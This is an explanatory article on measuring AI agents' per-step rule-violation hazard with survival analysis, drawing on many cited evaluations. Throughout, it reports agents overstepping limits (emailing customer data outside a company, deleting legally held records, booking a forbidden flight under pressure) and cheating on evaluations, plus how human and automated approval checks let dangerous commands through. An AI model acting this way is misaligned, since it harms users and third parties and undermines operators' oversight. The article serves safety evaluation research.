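# Measuring how likely an AI agent is to break a rule at each step

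## What a per-step violation probability is

The per-step violation probability of an AI agent is the chance that the agent breaks a rule at the next step, given that it has broken none so far. Statisticians call this kind of probability a hazard, a term from survival analysis, which is the study of how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Researchers who test AI agents have started to use the term because an agent takes many steps on a long task, and its chance of breaking a rule at some point in the task depends on how the hazard changes from step to step.

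An agent here is a language model that uses tools. It picks an action, such as opening a file, reads the result, and picks the next action, until the task ends. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an ordinary office case in which a user asks the agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails containing personal details, and saves the material to a working file. It then sends the summary through an external email service, with the raw customer data included in the email.

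Everything from the user's request to the sent email is one run. If each tool call counts as one step, this run has four. If the company forbids customer data to leave its systems, the run contains a violation at step four. The agent had permission to read the emails and to write to the team, but the sequence of actions broke the rule. Other violations take a single action. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a coding case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The rule also doesn't have to be written down. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules explicitly disallow or that lies outside the scope of the task.

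### From single steps to whole runs

Let T be the step at which a run has its first violation. The hazard at step t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

the probability that the first violation comes at step t, given that none came earlier. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, use the same definition for the steps of an agent. To estimate h(t), an analyst takes the runs that are still under way at step t with no violation so far, which together form the risk set, and works out what share of them have their first violation there.

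A run stays clean for n steps only if it gets through step 1, then through step 2 having got through step 1, and so on. The chance of that is the product of all the terms 1 − h(t). The run-level violation rate, the share of runs with at least one violation, is the remainder:

R(n) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each h(t) is already conditional on no earlier violation. It does assume that every run lasts n steps. If a run stops sooner without a violation, statisticians call it right-censored, because it gives only a lower limit on the time to a violation.

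If 1,000 runs all reach a limit of 100 steps and the hazard is a constant 0.2%, we expect two violations at step 1. At step 100, about 820 runs remain in the risk set, so we expect 1.6 first violations, which is still 0.2% of the runs at risk. Dividing by the original 1,000 runs would give 0.16% and make the hazard appear to fall. Over all 100 steps, the probability that a run has a violation is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, so we expect about 181 runs with a violation. Multiplying 100 by 0.2% gives 20%, which is slightly too high because a run can have only one first violation.

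If the same agent works for 200 steps, the run-level rate becomes 1 − 0.998^200, about 33%. The longer run is much riskier even though the agent is no more likely to break a rule at step 200 than at step 1. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of getting through it, as Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) explains. Here, the chance of finishing without a violation falls from 0.82 at 100 steps to 0.82², or 0.67, at 200. Ord modelled failure at research-engineering tasks, per minute that a human would need for them. A constant hazard fit those failures well, which is no evidence that rule-breaking follows the same pattern, but the squaring rule holds for any constant hazard.

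Dhodapkar and Pishori report in *SafetyDrift* that every unsupervised agent in their model eventually commits a violation, whatever state it starts in. A constant hazard of 0.2%, or even 0.0002%, would have the same result over unlimited time, so this finding alone doesn't show that the risk escalates. In practice, the probability of a violation within a set number of steps matters more.

Run length and hazard can also change together. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on realistic work tasks with and without "persistence", which combined instructions at the start to complete the job with later re-prompts to continue. In 439 pairs of runs, only the persistent run broke a rule. Half of these violations came before any re-prompt, so the re-prompts and the extra steps that followed them can account for at most half of the increase. The opening instructions must account for the other half,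 whether by making the agent more likely to break a rule at each step or by keeping it working longer before it first stopped.

### What published figures measure

Most published figures are run-level rates. A prominent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The title uses "hazard" in its everyday sense of a danger. The tracker measures cheating as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models listed, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8%, according to Faisal, who adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

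These numbers show that one model cheats in far more runs than another, but they don't give a hazard without the length of the runs. If each run had lasted 100 steps, a constant hazard of about 0.008% would produce the figure for Astra, and one of about 1% the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With ten-step runs, the hazards would be roughly 0.08% and 9%. Differences in run length could even reverse a ranking. A model that breaks a rule in 10% of its 20-step runs has a higher constant hazard (about 0.5%) than one that does so in 15% of its 100-step runs (about 0.16%).

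AISI's judge, a language model, labels single actions as well as whole runs, but the rate that the institute published is the percentage of runs with an attempt to cheat. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 53 either count only whole runs, episodes or tasks, or state no limit in the unit they count. Only 26 release step-by-step logs, and six of those release them only in part. There can be good reasons to prefer the run as the unit. In one environment of *MetaAct* (2026), agents without added constraints often ended their runs within a step or two of an error and took 220 actions over 20 runs, while agents under constraints took 625 actions. A rate per action would have compared very different amounts of work, so the paper uses the run-level rate as its main measure there.

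Even when the length of the runs is known, a run-level rate cannot show whether the hazard rises or falls during a run, because the product in the formula is the same whatever the order of its terms. Suppose the hazard in the 100-step example is 0.1% in one half of the run and 0.3% in the other. The run-level rate is 18% whichever half comes first, the same as for a constant hazard of 0.2%. The table gives the expected number of runs, out of 1,000, with at least one violation by a given step. For the last column, the hazard of steps 51 to 100 continues to step 200.

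| Hazard | By step 50 | By step 100 | By step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: 0.2% throughout | 95 | 181 | 330 |
| Rising: 0.1%, then 0.3% | 49 | 181 | 394 |
| Falling: 0.3%, then 0.1% | 139 | 181 | 259 |

These agents all have an 18% chance of breaking the rule by step 100, so an evaluator who stops every run there cannot tell them apart, but a customer who lets them run to step 200 will notice the difference.

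Real agents show such different shapes, at least in a toy setting. Bogdanov and colleagues gave agents 20 chances either to take a small reward, which ended the run, or to keep waiting for a larger one. Taking the small reward broke no rule, so the test measured patience more than obedience, but it produced the same kind of step-by-step data. Agents gave in during 17.6% of the 84,540 runs. A constant hazard of just under 1% per step would produce the same total, but 6.2% of agents gave in at the first step, and the hazard averaged about 0.7% over the other nineteen. The pattern also differed among the eight models, all of them old by now. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had nearly flat hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had two peaks, one of them late.

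### Two meanings of escalation

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of a violation stays level, falls or rises during a run, partly because "escalation" can mean two things. It can mean that the risk rises with the number of steps taken, so that a run with no violations so far is more likely to have one at step 90 than at step 10. It can also mean that the risk rises once a run has had a violation. An agent can show either pattern without the other, and the two are relevant to different decisions.

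Whether the hazard rises with elapsed steps affects how long to let an agent work. Bouke derives a formula for the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk within a chosen tolerance. If the hazard is constant and only a violation can end a run early, the formula reduces to ln(1 − ε) / ln(1 − h), rounded down, where ε is the tolerance and h is the hazard. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 52 steps for a constant hazard of 0.2%, 68 for the rising hazard in the table, and 35 for the falling one. The hazard's shape also determines whether splitting a job into shorter runs reduces the risk. Suppose two runs of 50 steps can do the work of one run of 100, and each starts again at the hazard of step 1. The risk stays at 18% under the constant hazard and drops to 9.5% under the rising one. Under the falling hazard it increases to 26%, because the agent goes through the high-risk early steps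 twice.

In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), violations grew more frequent as a run went on. Agents had to respect locks on files while events switched some of the locks on and off. Agents built on two small Qwen models broke the rule increasingly often in later turns when they acted without written reasoning, but rarely when they reasoned first. The rise came after the first switch of a lock, so the number of steps may matter less than what happened during them. The same may be true of the office task. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild risk state, judged by the data it had seen and the tools it had used, had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% from any state. The 85% may be too high, since the labelling could not check whether an agent had removed the personal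 data before it sent an email. Still, the risk can clearly grow during a run, because an agent can leak only the customer records it has read, and it reads more of them as it works.

Whether to stop an agent after a first, perhaps minor, violation depends partly on whether further violations then become more likely. The relevant quantity is the repeat-violation rate, the chance per step of a further violation in a run that has already had one. It can't be read from the hazard or the run-level rate, because both stop counting at the first violation. In the example, the 181 runs with a violation have about 9,300 steps left in total after their first violations. If the repeat-violation rate is 0.2%, the same as the hazard, those steps bring about 19 further violations. At 2% they bring about 186, yet the run-level rate is 18% in both cases. Stopping each run at its first violation gives up the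 same 9,300 steps of work at either rate, but prevents ten times as many violations if the rate is 2%. For a single run with 50 steps to go, the chance of another violation is 9.5% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher.

Some evidence suggests that lesser lapses tend to follow one another. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) looked at tool calls that depart from the standard path through a task. After one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too, against a baseline of 18.1%. The analysis compared calls within the same run, so a few runs that were erratic throughout would not produce the effect by themselves. But leaving the standard path breaks no rule, so it would take separate evidence to show whether violations follow one another in the same way.

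The two meanings are easy to confuse in data. With the hazard still at 0.2% and the repeat-violation rate still at 2%, counting every violation, first or repeated, across all 1,000 runs gives a rate of 0.2% at step 1 and about 0.5% at step 100. The rate rises because about 18% of the runs have already had a violation by step 100. A chart of these rates would climb steadily and could suggest that each agent becomes more likely to break the rule over time, although a run with no violations so far is no more likely to have one at step 100 than at step 1.

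## Three accounts of how risk changes during a run

Researchers have argued that the hazard stays level, falls or rises during a run. The arguments for a level or falling hazard use data on how often agents complete tasks of different lengths. The argument for a rising hazard uses data on what agents do after particular events in a run, such as a wrong turn, a blocked route or an earlier decision. Broken rules appear only in some of the work on rising hazards.

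### A level hazard

The level account began as an explanation of failed tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and compared the results with how long people took on the same tasks. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, so METR described each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks where the agent has a 50% chance of success.

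Toby Ord wondered what it could mean for an agent to manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, since the longer task might just be two eight-hour tasks in a row. His answer, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, was that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to succeed at every one. If each minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, the chance of success on a task of t minutes is

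S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The subtasks don't have to be equally long or equally hard. The model only requires that an hour-long task be as risky as six ten-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by 40 one-minute tasks.

This model is attractively simple because one number per agent fixes the whole curve, whereas METR's log-logistic curve needs two. Ord found that his curve fit about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others, but he didn't compare the two with a formal test and called for someone to do one. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, which is easy to check. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR put the two horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 within the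 noise.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons had also doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. This fits a constant hazard that halves every seven months, but it fits a hazard that changes during the task just as well because, as Ord pointed out, lowering the hazard by the same factor throughout a task stretches any survival curve evenly.

The idea of a chain in which any link can fail arguably suits violations better than it suits failed tasks. An agent can often still complete a task after writing a faulty function, because it can fix the function before the task ends, but it can't take back customer records it has emailed outside the company, and one such email means the run contains a violation. The assumption of equal risk suits violations less well. Many steps give the agent no chance to break a rule, while a few, such as choosing an email service, carry nearly all of the risk.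 A constant hazard per step would then have to be an average over many tasks whose dangerous steps come at different points.

People did not fit the model. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took around 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would imply 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve, but the actual rate at twelve hours was above 20%. (Ord's text gives 12.5% at six hours and 6.25% at twelve. Those figures halve the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas his model squares it.) Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the human curve might combine people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

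### A falling hazard

By February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant hazard for agents too. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step up in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale, s, sets how long the agent typically lasts. The shape, k, sets how the hazard changes, because the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does in an ageing machine. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. At k = 0.6, for example, it drops by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles, so it is 60% lower at minute 60 than at minute 6.

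Every model's value was below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's values for leading models lay between 0.6 and 0.9, and Ord says the models cluster around 0.6. The value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards at every point in a task, but the shape of the curve hardly changed between generations.

The table gives the success rates that these shapes imply for tasks shorter and longer than the 50% horizon.

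| Task length | k = 1 (level) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last column accounts for the human result that the constant hazard could not explain. Twelve hours is eight times the human horizon of 1.5 hours, and the curve gives a 22% success rate at that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is no longer an anomaly either, since it corresponds to a k of about 0.83. For a given 50% horizon, a low k means more successes on very long tasks and more failures on very short ones, so it isn't good or bad in itself.

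Ord didn't regard the better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models attempted tasks from the same collection. For instance, if the human times are only a rough guide to how hard the tasks are for an agent, the noise would flatten every model's curve and lower every k.

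Ord also reported that METR's log-logistic curve fit slightly better than the Weibull, but he leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. The choice makes little difference near the 50% horizon. But in one of Ord's examples, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Anyone who wants to keep the chance of a violation below 1% needs that part of the curve, where two curves that fit about equally well differ most.

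A falling hazard would make sense if most failures came from misunderstanding the task. An agent that misreads its instructions goes wrong early, while one that reads them correctly has a workable plan for the rest of the run. The risk of violations could also fall if an agent that looks up the rules at the start and plans around them has little reason to break them later. In the waiting game that Bogdanov and colleagues ran, the hazard was high at the first step, which partly fits this pattern.

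### Task length as difficulty

METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, but not when in a run it went wrong. To get a hazard from them, Ord and Hamilton had to treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, named after a standard method for turning two chess players' ratings into odds, offers an explanation that doesn't need this assumption. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and the hardest one may decide the outcome.

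Hilton's model is a contest of random numbers. The task draws n_T numbers, where n_T is proportional to its length, and the agent draws n_M numbers, where n_M stands for its ability. The agent succeeds if it draws the highest number of all. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

n_M / (n_M + n_T).

Under this model, an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of one length will succeed on 33% of tasks twice as long and 11% of tasks eight times as long. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives similar rates, 35% and 9%. The model also makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon is 15 minutes and 50% horizon is 59 minutes.

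The formula is METR's log-logistic curve with its slope fixed at 1, so Hilton could check it against the slopes that METR's code produces. The slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and 12 were below 1. Hilton had expected slopes slightly under 1, because noise in the human times would flatten the curve. The slope for people was 0.56, which is harder to attribute to noise.

In this model, the agent has no hazard within a run. The hardest subtask may come in the first minute or the last, and the success rate falls with task length only because longer tasks tend to be harder. Hilton accepted that agents also fail at easier subtasks, which the model leaves out. Ord replied in a comment on the post that he saw the constant hazard as a null hypothesis and expected a better model to replace it eventually. He thought a more natural model would have the agent face a series of subtasks of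 varying difficulty. His own model would be the limiting case in which all the subtasks are equally hard, and at the other limit the hardest subtask alone would determine whether the agent succeeds.

The same explanation could apply to violations. Suppose agents break rules more often on long tasks, even after an analyst adjusts for the number of steps. The agents may have become more likely to break a rule as they worked, or the longer tasks may have been more likely to include a request that no agent could meet within the rules.

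Zhao proved in November 2026 that differences between tasks can produce the curves that seemed to show a falling hazard, even if the hazard rises within every task. Repeated runs of METR's tasks tentatively suggested a rising hazard for several frontier models, but that result depends on assumptions that the data cannot test.

### A rising hazard

The case for a rising hazard comes from following agents through single runs. Wilson Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 practical tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee focused on the 515 model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference. He classed a tool call as off-path if the tool appeared in no more than half of the successful runs for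 that task.

The rise after an off-path call, described in the previous section, averaged 22.7 points. It was 24.7 points in runs that later failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded, which suggests that agents in the successful runs returned to the path slightly more often.

By itself, this effect raises the risk only over the first few calls. If the chance of an off-path call is the baseline 18.1% after an on-path call and 40.8% after an off-path one, an agent that starts on the path has an 18.1% chance of being off it after one call, 22.2% after two, and 23.4% after five, where the rate levels off. For the risk to keep climbing through a long run, each lapse must affect more than the next call, so that the effects of separate lapses add up.

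*Capable but Unreliable* measured the overlap between the tools an agent had used so far and the usual tools for the task. Halfway through, this overlap did not differ significantly between successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. A small gap appeared three quarters of the way through and had grown by the end. This counts against the idea that one fatal early mistake decides most runs. However, every agent has used only a few tools early in a run, so the overlap can't differ much at that point, and the runs may begin to diverge before this measure can detect it.

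*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on where errors enter long runs, gives some reason to suspect this. It cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late. According to the review, hard tasks may cause both early and late errors, which would make the early errors look like a cause of the late ones. In the review, this caveat does not apply to Lee's comparison because the model and the task stay the same.

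An agent may make more mistakes because it can see its earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with a simple task in which models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, and errors in the history caused further errors, in both large and small models. Models stayed accurate for longer when they could see only their most recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that reasoning before each answer removed the effect of past errors. Reasoning similarly kept small Qwen models from violating file locks in the experiment described in the previous section.

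Like departures from the usual tools, though, wrong totals break no rule.

### When agents break rules

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that agents rarely set out to break a rule, and resort to breaking one when the permitted options have failed. In one of their travel-planning tasks, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9:00 without using a plane. It looked up the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried some alternatives, and then decided to book a flight as an exception. When the request wasn't urgent, the agent also ran out of permitted options, but it declined. In a run like this, the hazard is close to zero until the agent discovers that it can't finish the task without breaking the rule, and then the hazard rises sharply.

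This was one selected example, but the paper's broader measurements also show less compliance under pressure. GPT-4o, now an old model, satisfied 71% of the applicable constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure. These figures are averages over all the steps of a run, so they can't show when compliance began to fall. A preliminary test with runs of more than 50 steps found lower cumulative pass rates, but longer runs would have lower rates even if the hazard were constant.

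In November 2026, a team at NAVER AI Lab published two studies of persistence, both with tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. Both studies created persistence with the opening instructions and re-prompts described in the previous section, and sent at most six re-prompts per run. In one task from *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to bring a store of records below a size limit. Deleting every record that the rules allowed still left the store too large, so an agent could reach the limit only by deleting records under a legal hold. Across four models and three tasks, persistence doubled the violation rate, from 29.2% to 58.3%.

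The larger study, *Unfinished-Bench*, ran 12 open models on 97 scenarios. Persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this increase, because 98.3% of violations of document rules in the persistent runs came after one of the agent's tools had returned the rule's text.

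Half of the added violations came before any re-prompt, as the previous section noted, so agents giving in to mounting pressure may not explain the whole increase. Longer runs could explain a large part of it, since the median number of tool calls went from 22 to 41. If every tool call carried the same risk in both conditions, the extra length alone would raise a rate of 4.7% to 8.6%, almost exactly what the study found for rules that the user had stated. For rules in documents, it would raise 32.2% to about 52%, well above the actual 43.6%. The calculation is rough because it applies one median to models with very different violation rates. Still, persistence could have added this many violations without making the agent any more likely to break a rule at each step.

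One result from Lee and colleagues is harder to explain by run length. A commercial model, gpt-5.6-luna, broke no rule in 48 runs without persistence but broke a rule in 13 of 48 runs with it, and 11 of those 13 violations were in the storage task. Such a sharp change on one task suggests that the instruction to finish altered how the model responded to the dead end. However, the study scored only the final state of the system, so the data don't show whether the agent broke the rule at once or after several re-prompts. The study also tested oversight by a simulated user who kept asking the agent for its reasons. With persistence on, this cut the violation rate of the three other models from 68.8% to 41.7%, close to their 38.9% without persistence.

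An agent can also lose the rule during a run. When a run gets long, many systems replace the earlier part of the agent's context with a summary, which may omit a restriction. In a case from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an operator asked for a plan to undo a failed software release but forbade the agent to carry it out. Two runs took the same first two steps, then diverged at the third because the restriction had disappeared from one agent's context. Such a loss is more likely in longer runs but can happen early, as it did here.

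Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, measured how a single earlier decision changes the risk. They gave 13 open-weight models queues of ten requests, such as requests to delete old files. The seventh item in each queue was off limits, for instance because of an active legal hold. In half of the queues, the third item was a file whose legal hold had ended, so the agent was right to delete it. In the other half, the third item was an ordinary file, and everything else was identical.

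After the correct deletion, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning wrongly deleted the seventh item in 53% of queues, compared with 5.5% after an ordinary file. Qwen3.5-9B went from one violation in 192 queues to 45. Violations increased in all 13 models, although for two the difference could be due to chance. Editing the history so that the agent appeared to have skipped the third item made most of the affected models tested more likely to skip the seventh as well. The agents seemed to repeat their earlier decision without checking whether the hold on the new file was still active.

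This is escalation in a run with no violation so far, because the earlier decision was correct. But the risk rises in one jump, since a single precedent raised the violation rate and three more added little. Averaged over many runs, jumps like this could still look like a steady climb. Suppose each earlier item has a 10% chance of being such a precedent, and the effect doesn't fade. Then 10% of agents have already seen a precedent if the restricted file is second in the queue, and 86% have if it is twentieth. Nemotron's average violation rate would rise from about 10% to about 47% between those positions, even though no agent's risk changed more than once.

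It is less clear whether an actual violation makes another one more likely. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models a log containing three harmful actions and a choice of what to do next. With a neutral prompt, the strongest models almost always stopped doing harm, while several others often continued. The experiment never paired the neutral prompt with a harmless log, so it can't show how much of this harm was due to the history. When the prompt told the models to stay consistent with their past behaviour, the strongest models chose a harmful action more than 90% of the time after a harmful log, but rarely after a harmless one. How often these models repeat a violation may depend heavily on whether the prompt encourages them to carry on as before.

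### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ most in which event they count, and the rates of failure and rule-breaking can move in opposite directions. In the persistence studies, an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, so every complete success involved a violation. When pressure rose in Jiang and Tang's tasks, GPT-4o followed fewer of the rules but reached its goal more often, in 69% of cases rather than 61%. In such tasks, an agent's chance of failure may fall late in a run because its chance of a violation has risen. Ord's and Hamilton's curves describe failure, so even if the hazard of failure falls during a run, violations may not become rarer.

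The accounts also make different assumptions about recovery. In Ord's original model, one failed subtask ends the attempt, whereas in Lee's data some agents return to the usual path after a lapse. A violation may be impossible to undo, but an agent can often get out of the situation that leads to one, for example by stopping at a dead end and reporting the problem. If agents usually do this, the risk rises and then falls within a run, and the average may stay roughly level. Persistence makes stopping harder, which may be why persistence has such a large effect on tasks that can't be finished within the rules.

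In Ord's and Hamilton's accounts, the hazard depends on how far the agent has got, whereas in the studies of dead ends and precedents it depends on what has happened to the agent along the way. Suppose one agent has worked through 100 uneventful steps and another reaches a dead end at step 5. If the hazard rises with time, the first agent is more likely to break a rule, and limiting the number of steps would help. If events matter more, the second agent is the more likely to break one, and it would be better to bring in a person at the dead end, however early it comes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a result that points towards events. In Vending-Bench, a long simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business, every model broke down in some runs, but the breakdowns did not coincide with the agent's context filling up.

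Differences between runs could also produce a falling or rising hazard, even if the risk does not change within any single run. Some researchers doubt that existing records are enough to tell the accounts apart. Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, with each shorter version forming the start of the longer ones, and inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

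## The case that published records cannot decide

A fourth position is that the published evidence is too thin to show whether the hazard stays level, falls or rises. Bouke gives the most detailed argument for this, without taking a side on the shape of the hazard. The paper models a run as a competition between several possible endings, works out what a log must contain to estimate the model, and checks whether published evaluations record it.

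### Endings that compete

At each step in the model, the agent completes the task within the rules, stops safely, escapes, or carries on. Stopping safely means declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person, and then doing nothing more. An escape is an action that takes effect outside the limits the operator set, in other words a violation that worked. If the budget of steps runs out first, the run is right-censored. (Bouke calls each step an "attempt", which is easy to confuse with an attempt to break a rule.)

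For a run still under way at step t, let s(t) be the chance that it completes the task there, g(t) the chance that it stops safely, and e(t) the chance that it escapes. Their sum, u(t), is the total chance that the run ends at that step. A monitor that can shut the agent down would add a fourth term. The share of runs that escape within K steps, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence, is

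F(K) = e(1) + e(2) × [1 − u(1)] + … + e(K) × [1 − u(1)] × … × [1 − u(K−1)].

Each term is the chance that a run lasts until a given step and escapes there. Unlike the run-level formula in the first section, this one doesn't assume that every run without a violation lasts the full K steps. If the chances stay the same throughout the run, it simplifies to

F(K) = (e/u) × [1 − (1 − u)^K].

Bouke's example has a budget of ten steps and no safe stopping. If escape and completion each have a 1% chance per step, 9.1% of runs escape (the paper prints 9.2%). If each has a 10% chance, 44.6% escape. Escape and completion are equally likely in both cases, so with unlimited steps half the runs would escape in either case. The results differ at step ten because 82% of runs are still under way in the 1% case, compared with 11% in the 10% case.

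The run-level rate can also change while the escape hazard stays the same. Suppose the escape hazard is 0.2% per step and an agent has a 3% chance per step of finishing its task. With no step limit, the agent will escape in 6.3% of runs. On harder tasks, where its chance of finishing is 1% per step, it will escape in 16.7% of runs because they last longer. If we tolerate escapes in up to 10% of runs, the easier tasks need no step limit, while the harder ones need a limit of 75 steps. If a task is impossible within the rules and the agent never stops by itself, it is certain to escape eventually unless a monitor or the budget stops it.

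The same problem arises in medicine. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) describes a hypothetical trial in which a treatment halves the hazard of death from one disease and leaves the hazard of death from other causes unchanged. The share of patients who eventually die of other causes still rises from a third to a half, because more patients live long enough to die of them.

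### Attempts and successes

Bouke also splits the escape hazard in two:

e(t) = a(t) × b(t).

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits at step t, and b is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. The run continues after a blocked attempt, which has probability a × (1 − b). If a log of 10,000 steps contains 30 blocked attempts and ten successful ones, a is 0.4%, b is 25% and e is 0.1%. If the log contains only the ten successes, we can calculate e but not a or b.

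Bouke illustrates the split with *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), which gave agents a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments. On prompts that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1, an old model, attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. Bouke takes both figures to come from the same runs, which would mean half of the attempts succeeded.

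Yu and colleagues measured attempts in a version of the bank that blocked every prohibited transfer, and completed violations in a version that let them all through. Each version had 50 runs per type of prompt. A rate of 41% is impossible in 50 runs because it would mean 20.5 runs, but 41 out of 50 is 82%, and 41 out of 100 is 41%. It looks as though 41 runs in each version contained a violation and the 41% was calculated over both versions together. If so, the gap between 82% and 41% comes from the experiment's design, which blocked every prohibited transfer in half of the runs.

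A cleaner example is *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025), which gave agents an unsolvable quiz and forbade them to cheat. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, while o3 tried in four of 25 and succeeded in two. These models, both now old, are hard to tell apart by their success rates (12% and 8%), but their attempt rates were far apart (92% and 16%). Ivanov adds that some agents gave up when they had almost succeeded, so the low success rate wasn't all due to the defences.

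There can also be many blocked attempts. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under strict permissions, 675 of 2,051 runs had at least one blocked action. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 denials each. Some of these may not be attempts to break a rule, since an agent may hit the network block while trying to download ordinary software. But a record of successful violations would leave out all of them.

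Escalation is hard to identify because a change in blocking can look like a change in the agent. The table shows three runs in which something changes halfway through.

| What changes | Attempts per step | Share that succeed | Successful violations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries more often | 0.2%, then 0.4% | 50% throughout | 0.1%, then 0.2% |
| The blocking gets weaker | 0.2% throughout | 50%, then 100% | 0.1%, then 0.2% |
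| The agent tries more often and the blocking gets stronger | 0.2%, then 0.4% | 50%, then 25% | 0.1% throughout |

The agent escalated in the first and third rows, but someone who sees only the last column would conclude that it escalated in the first two and stayed the same in the third.

Blocking does change during real sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve commands from the company's coding agent. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command appeared. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If an agent attempted dangerous commands at a constant rate, this loss of attention would let about 14% more of them through.

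A larger jump is possible when the system switches from one kind of check to another. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers overall. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At those rates, the share of dangerous commands that get through would rise from 11% to 86%, nearly eightfold, with no change in the agent. The real jump is probably smaller, because a user asked for approval after several blocks may look more carefully than a tester did. When there is no user to ask, the system ends the run instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so the agents that make the most blocked attempts drop out of the data.

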